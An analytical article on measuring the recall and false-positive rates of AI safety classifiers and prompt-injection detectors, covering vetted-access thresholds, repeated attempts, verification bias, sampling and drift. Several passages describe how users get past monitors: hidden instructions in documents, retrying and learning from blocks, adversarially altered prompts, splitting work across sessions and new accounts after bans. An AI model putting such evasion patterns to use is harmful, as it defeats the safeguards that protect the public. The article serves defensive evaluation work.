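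Biswas set thresholds for three downloadable detectors so that each flagged 1% of 399 benign prompts, then applied the same thresholds to other material, including emails and tables with instructions hidden in them. The hidden instructions changed the model's behaviour without asking for anything harmful in itself, for example by making it answer in another language. Biswas also ran the test on a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, prompting it to judge whether each text contained an attack.

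| Detector | Attacks missed, original source | Attacks missed, hidden in documents | Benign documents flagged | Benign prompts with suspicious words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 53.2% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 83.7% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 31.2% | 80.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

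The three purpose-built detectors missed 69% to 97% of the attacks hidden in documents. They already missed 53% to 84% on the original source, so applying the same threshold to new material added only 13 to 16 percentage points. Recall can also rise on new material. The detectors missed 1% to 14% of a collection of jailbreak prompts, which resemble the attacks they were built to catch.

The false positive rates are stronger evidence that thresholds transfer poorly. A threshold meant to flag 1% of benign text flagged between 0.1% and 46% of it. The 1% was also imprecise to begin with, because 1% of 399 prompts is only about four. The true rate on similar prompts could easily have been 0.4% or 2.5%.

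ProtectAI-v2 and the Qwen judge failed on the documents for different reasons. ProtectAI-v2's area under the ROC curve fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing, so no new threshold would have made it useful there. The judge's area was 0.91. It still ranked most attacks above most benign documents, but it scored both lower than on the original source, so the old threshold was too high. It flagged only a tenth as many benign documents as intended, which left room to lower the threshold and catch more attacks. A developer who looked only at miss rates would think the judge was worse, because it missed 80.5% of attacks and ProtectAI-v2 missed 69.3%.

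Biswas emphasises that the detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, with an average score of 1% or less. For the three purpose-built detectors, though, this follows largely from their thresholds, which were 2.8% or lower, so any attack they missed must have scored below 2.8%.

The scores would still be a poor basis for the cost rule. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 scored 69.3% of the hidden attacks and 85.5% of the benign documents below its threshold of 0.4%, so a low score reduced the odds of an attack by only about a fifth. Read as a probability, a score below 0.4% would mean that fewer than one such document in 250 contained an attack, but in the test about one in seven did. Attacks are probably rarer in real use, which would lower that share without making the score more informative.

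The usual summary of calibration can hide this problem because it compares scores with outcomes across all inputs, most of which are benign. On documents with hidden scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a pooled calibration error of only 0.06, although its average score for the attacks was about 9%. Developers who want to use the cost rule should check calibration separately for each kind of input, particularly among low scores. They should also set separate thresholds for typed questions and retrieved documents, using benign examples of each from the product where the classifier will run.

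### Separate thresholds for vetted users

A developer can also set different thresholds for different people. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give vetted professionals fuller answers on restricted subjects, though both say these programmes change the safeguards in general, rather than a threshold specifically.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, with safeguards designed for biological research and development. The model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* announced three tiers of access for security professionals, with classifiers that block less. Applicants choose the tier that suits their work.

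OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for a similar programme. The programme is open to organisations, which must prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission. The terms cover work such as vaccine development, diagnostics and public health. Organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and the terms also call for controls against misuse by insiders, including a named person who oversees access. OpenAI says these checks help it tell credible users from "actors without a legitimate scientific need".

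The cost rule explains why a higher threshold for vetted researchers can be sensible even if a miss is just as bad in both groups. Suppose one virology query in 1,000 from the public is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 from vetted researchers, and a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. With the invented classifier, the low threshold does the least total harm for the public, and the high threshold does the least for researchers. Evidence that a query is harmful must be about 100 times stronger to justify flagging a researcher, because researchers are 100 times less likely to be asking for a harmful reason.

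Vetting has to be very good to make that much difference. Suppose ten of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and the developer rejects nine of them along with a fifth of the honest applicants. It then admits one malicious person and 7,992 honest ones, so the malicious share falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. That would justify the middle threshold but not the high one. The checks may also discourage some malicious people from applying, and organisations that could lose access have a reason to watch their staff.

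However, a miss may do more harm among vetted users, because a professional with a laboratory can do more with a dangerous answer than most members of the public could. If a miss there were 100 times as harmful, that would cancel out the hundredfold drop in prevalence. This is a good reason to keep monitoring vetted users and to limit each one to the capabilities their work requires.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model then acts as if the threshold were lower for these users, so anyone flagged by mistake will get more false refusals.

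Access programmes also affect people outside them. Suppose vetted researchers send 900,000 of a million virology queries, and almost none of the 1,000 harmful ones. Once those researchers move to their own programme, about one in 100 of the remaining queries is harmful. If missing a harmful query is counted as 10,000 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the best policy by that measure is to flag all the remaining queries. A student or an independent researcher could then find the public model stricter than it was before the programme existed. OpenAI's biology programme admits only organisations. At launch, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

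## Does recall measured before release hold in use?

After a classifier blocks a query, the user can send another, but most tests score each query only once. If a classifier catches each harmful query with a probability of 94.8%, the nuclear classifier's recall in its test, and the results are independent, the chance that it catches all of n queries is 0.948ⁿ. Someone who sends 13 queries then has an even chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who sends 44 has a 90% chance.

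The same 13 queries would almost certainly expose the user, though, because the chance that the classifier misses all of them is 0.052¹³, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The same recall per query is therefore much more effective for finding accounts to investigate than for blocking every answer.

| Recall per query | Chance that at least one of 13 queries gets through | Chance that the classifier never flags the user |
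|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.9% | 5.5% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 94.8% | 50% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 12% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 1.3% | almost 0 |

A classifier with 20% recall would be nearly useless for blocking, but it would still flag 94.5% of the people who send 13 harmful queries.

Which column matters more depends on how much help a dangerous user needs. OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one safeguard, because it expects that someone making a biological or chemical weapon would need repeated help tailored to their problems. If the company only blocks flagged queries, a person who needs five answers would have to send about 96 queries on average. If it also bans the account at the first flag, the person's first five queries must all get through, and the chance of that is about one in 2.6 million.

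Banning at the third flag instead would raise the chance to only about one in 137,000 and spare many honest users a ban. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per query, someone who sends 1,000 benign queries has a 63% chance of at least one flag but only an 8% chance of three or more.

### When tries aren't independent

These calculations can be wrong in either direction. In each case below, the classifier catches 94.8% of users' first harmful queries, so a test with one query per user would show the same recall in every case.

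| How misses arise | At least one of 13 queries gets through | The classifier never flags the user |
|---|---|---|
| Every query has a separate 5.2% chance of a miss | 50% | almost 0 |
| The classifier misses everything from 5.2% of users and nothing from the rest | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| The chance of a miss starts at 5.2% and rises by five points after each block | 99.8% | almost 0 |

The second row describes a classifier with a gap, such as a subject or language it handles badly. Most users are blocked however often they try, because a near-copy of a blocked query will probably be blocked too. But a user whose queries fall in the gap gets every answer and is never noticed. In the third row, users learn from each block, and their chance of having received an answer passes 50% at the fifth try instead of the thirteenth.

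Real users probably do some of both. Blocking may then work better or worse than independence implies, but account monitoring can only work worse, because a 5.2% chance of never flagging someone is far higher than the near-zero chance under independence.

Account monitoring also requires the company to know which queries come from the same person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, so flags on it would be weak evidence about any one of them. In another case, an operator whose accounts Anthropic had banned was back within days. If someone opens a new account after every ban, the one-in-2.6-million chance no longer applies, and they again need about 96 queries. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by letting companies that build on its models attach an identifier to each end user's traffic.

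### The 98.7% figure

In April 2025, OpenAI reported 98.7% recall for a monitor it had added to its o3 and o4-mini models for biological and chemical risks (OpenAI, 2025). The monitor is a reasoning model that can block the chatbot's answers. Red teamers had spent about 1,000 hours on biological risks and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI simulated what the monitor would have blocked in those conversations and counted four misses. The test did not include second tries after a block.

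These conversations are probably harder to catch than prompts generated from a written policy, because skilled people produced them by working on a real model. But the monitor missed only four, which is too few to estimate recall precisely. The 95% range for recall is 96.7% to 99.5%, so the monitor could miss anywhere from one such conversation in 200 to one in 30.

OpenAI says the simulation doesn't cover people who try new strategies after a block, and that the company relies on additional human monitoring for those cases. This is a large omission. The red teamers produced an unsafe conversation about every three hours, apparently without the monitor ever stopping them. If they had worked in exactly the same way with the monitor on, they would have produced four unsafe conversations in 1,000 hours. But a person who kept getting blocked would spend that time looking for what the monitor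 misses.

The figure is also a rate per conversation. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a conversation counts as caught if the monitor blocks only a late answer, after the user has read earlier ones. It doesn't give a false positive rate either, so the 98.7% could come from a threshold so strict that it blocks many harmless answers too.

The 83.8% recall of ChatGPT agent's monitor may be a better estimate of recall against persistent users, although borderline cases probably lowered it. The monitor's test included attacks that an earlier version had missed, and users who learn from blocks will tend to send the kind of query that has already worked.

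### Success over n attempts

OpenAI directly measured the effect of repeated attempts on GPT-6 Astra. Automated attackers held conversations with the model over several turns and adapted to its answers. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it avoided unsafe help in all n attempts, and plotted the success rate against n. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which were quite different from those used in its training.

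The test covers the model without its classifiers, but a developer could test a classifier in the same way, by measuring the share of harmful tasks for which it let nothing through in n tries.

The share of tasks a system still blocks after repeated tries can't be calculated from its recall on single queries. Suppose a system blocks 98% of single tries. If every task has the same 2% chance of getting through each time, the system still blocks 0.98ⁿ of tasks after n tries, which is 82% after ten and 13% after 100. If instead a tenth of the tasks get through 20% of the time and the others never do, the average is still 2%, but the share blocked levels off at 90% however many tries the attacker makes. A developer would improve detection everywhere in the first system, but fix a few specific gaps in the second.

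OpenAI's fixed tests show how much recall can fall when attackers design prompts to get past a system. Without its monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 94.3% of severe biology prompts safely in OpenAI's ordinary refusal test. It refused only 10.3% of the severe biology prompts that attacker models had generated to get past GPT models.

Astra refused 98.2% of the same adversarial prompts. Half came from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise the prompts. However, the attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models, which partly explains Sol's low score. Astra's score could also fall once people have had time to design prompts to beat it.

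### Why misses are hard to count after release

After release, a company can see which conversations its classifier flagged but not which hazardous ones it missed. If staff review only flagged conversations, which is the most extreme form of partial verification bias, recall calculated from those conversations would be 100% even for a terrible classifier.

According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a test's predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased as long as the test result alone determines who gets checked. A random sample of flags is therefore enough to measure precision on live traffic, but measuring recall also requires checking some conversations the classifier passed.

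Medical researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals, 54% of which had the bias.

Two medical researchers, Begg and Greenes, devised a correction for studies in which doctors check only some of the people with negative results. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients scanned for cancer.

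| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the count leaves out most of the cancers the scan missed. If the patients who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result, dividing the detected and missed cancers by their respective biopsy rates gives about 67 detected out of 117, a sensitivity of 57%.

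The correction works badly when the checks find few misses, because each miss found then stands for many others. In this example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because its checks found no missed cases. Finding one would have reduced it to 70%.

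### Sampling the unflagged conversations

This problem is worse for hazard classifiers because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that in every million conversations, a classifier catches 948 harmful ones and misses 52. Experts read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations and use the number of harmful ones they find to estimate how many the classifier missed in total.

| Harmful conversations in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses per million | Estimated recall |
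|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 31% | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 8% | 200 | 83% |

The true recall is 94.8%, but no possible result gives an estimate close to it. The experts will most likely find no misses in the 10,000 conversations they read. By the rule of three, that result allows a miss rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 300 misses per million conversations. Recall could then be as low as 948 / (948 + 300), or 76%.

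Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of items a tester must label to measure recall is inversely proportional to prevalence. For a 95% margin of error, the number is roughly:

items to label = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / (margin² × prevalence)

If recall is 94.8% and one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, estimating recall to within three percentage points takes a sample of about 210,000 conversations. At five minutes each, reading them would take 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of one person's working time. If harmful conversations were ten times rarer, it would take ten times as long. The sample needed to estimate overall accuracy doesn't grow this way, because the formula for its size doesn't divide by prevalence.

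Lawyers use the same kind of sample when they search millions of documents for evidence in a lawsuit. After software sorts the documents, they read a random selection of the discarded ones to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. This works for them because relevant documents are fairly common. Suppose the software finds 8,000 relevant documents and discards a million. If a random sample of 3,000 discarded documents contains nothing relevant, the software probably missed at most 1,000, which means recall of at least 89%. That is a better guarantee than the classifier's developer gets, and it takes less than a third as much reading.

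A company could have a language model read the unflagged conversations and experts read only the flagged ones. But *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking positive results with a better method than negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A language model would probably miss some of the same disguised requests as the classifier. Privacy also limits all these methods, because the company has agreed not to keep some customers' conversations and so can't sample them later. In one of Anthropic's cases, a platform serving virologists used such an agreement to hide its content.

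### Better ways to find misses

In sampling by score, experts read a large share of the unflagged conversations that scored just under the threshold, where misses are most likely, and a small share of the rest. They then weight each finding to correct for the unequal selection. Marchant and Rubinstein developed a version that adjusts which items are sampled as labels come in. With the same number of labels, it matched or beat four other sampling methods in six of seven tests.

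Suppose 40 of the 52 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. If experts read half of that group, they will find about 20 misses and can estimate the group's total fairly well. If they also read 5,000 of the other 990,000 conversations, they will probably find nothing, but that group could still contain almost 600 misses. The lowest plausible recall would then be about 60%, which is lower than with simple random sampling.

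Sampling by score thus gives a good count of the hazardous conversations that scored just below the threshold, but a poor count of those the classifier rated as clearly harmless. Such misses may be common, since the prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested gave scores close to zero to most of the attacks they missed.

A second detector can find harmful conversations that the first classifier scored low, which lets evaluators estimate recall without reading random traffic. Suppose the first classifier catches 948 harmful conversations, including 474 of the 500 that the second detector finds. Its estimated recall is 474/500, or 94.8%, which implies about 1,000 harmful conversations in total. This estimate assumes that the two detectors' misses are unrelated. If another 200 harmful conversations were disguised well enough to get past both, the estimate would still be 94.8%, but the true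 recall would be 948/1,200, or 79%.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether other classifiers would flag 49 harmful inputs that had been altered so that one classifier rated them safe. Llama Guard flagged 37, and the best of the other classifiers flagged 46. This test favours the second classifier because the alterations targeted only the first. When the attack targeted both, 11 of 20 prompts got past both.

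OpenAI trains Astra's own refusals on biology separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. They may still make the same errors, especially if both learn from the same policy and similar examples. Developers could look for the monitor's misses with little effort by checking requests that the model refused but the monitor passed.

Seeded queries make the search unnecessary, because the company's own testers send known harmful queries through ordinary accounts and count how many the classifier catches. This tests the whole deployed system, including whether the classifier is switched on for a given product and whether flags reach a reviewer. Anthropic's red teamers did something similar by accident when they didn't know the nuclear classifier was running. But seeding measures recall only on queries the testers thought of, so it leaves out the same kinds of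 query as the test before release.

Of these methods, seeding is best for noticing that something has broken, and the second detector is best for finding unfamiliar misses. Neither replaces a random sample, the only method that doesn't depend on guessing what misses look like.

### Drift

A recall figure also becomes outdated as topics, users and the chatbot itself change. For each new model, OpenAI retrains the classifiers that use the model's internal activations, because activation patterns differ between models. Recall measured on one model therefore may not apply to its successor.

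The number of flags is a poor guide to whether recall has changed. If a classifier's flags on harmful conversations fall from 948 to 500 per million, its recall may have fallen, but fewer people may be attempting such conversations, or they may be using other models instead. One operator in Anthropic's report, for example, changed a platform to send other companies' more permissive models the biology prompts that Claude would normally refuse.

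Leong tested whether a company could use the classifier's scores to detect drift without labels. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ by more than a fixed amount. Leong ran it on four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful prompts and prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 altered prompts, most of them harmful.

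The monitor validly detected the change in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). In the other 106, it detected the change but also raised an alarm before the change or on a matching stream with no change, so Leong didn't count them as valid detections. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

The result is of limited use for hazard classifiers. A switch from harmless to mostly harmful traffic is a huge change, and Leong stresses that the test measures changes in scores, not lost accuracy. When only part of the traffic changed, that part had to reach about 20% before the monitor raised an alarm 80% of the time. Two methods that add up small deviations needed only 4% in a simulation, though they took more than 900 prompts. If harmful conversations rose tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the change would still affect less than 1% of traffic.

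When Leong mixed several kinds of benign traffic, such as code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because the thresholds had been set using more uniform prompts.

Score monitoring may miss the most worrying kind of drift, in which users disguise harmful prompts so that they score like harmless ones. Recall then falls sharply while the scores look normal. Leong also streamed prompts that had been altered until one classifier rated them safe, and the monitor on that classifier failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. A company can use score monitoring to detect changes in its users and decide when to run a new test, but not as a substitute for testing.

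### What misuse cases show about recall

Investigators sometimes find harmful use that a classifier missed. Anthropic says it finds suspicious activity through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Cases that begin with an outside tip are especially useful for checking recall, because the classifier did not select them.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biology cases. In one, the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a virus more transmissible, which led to a wider investigation. In another, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weakest models, which had looser safeguards. The classifier let through most of the work in the other three cases, which were a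 grant application about viruses related to smallpox and two projects on toxins.

These cases don't establish that the classifier catches one in five. Anthropic says it allowed the toxin work by design, because it built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons and the researchers were studying new compounds with possible medical uses. The toxin work is therefore evidence about the policy's limits, which recall can't measure, rather than a set of misses. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and new, and describes them as untypical of misuse.

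The report gives clearer evidence of misses outside biology. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group split its work between sessions so that no single session revealed the whole aim. The case shows that a user can be blocked many times and still get substantial help, but not how often that happens. Anthropic only recently launched classifiers aimed specifically at weapons development.

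Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may be the reason, but the absence of other cases is weak evidence for this, because Fable 5 was available for only part of the period and the report couldn't include undetected misuse.

One exercise in the report comes closer to a measurement. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Because the search selected activity by who the users were, it could find work that the classifiers had not flagged.

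If Anthropic said how many of the projects its policy restricts had triggered a flag, readers could roughly estimate the classifiers' recall per project for this group of users. Even if the classifiers had flagged all of ten restricted projects, they could still be missing a quarter of such projects.
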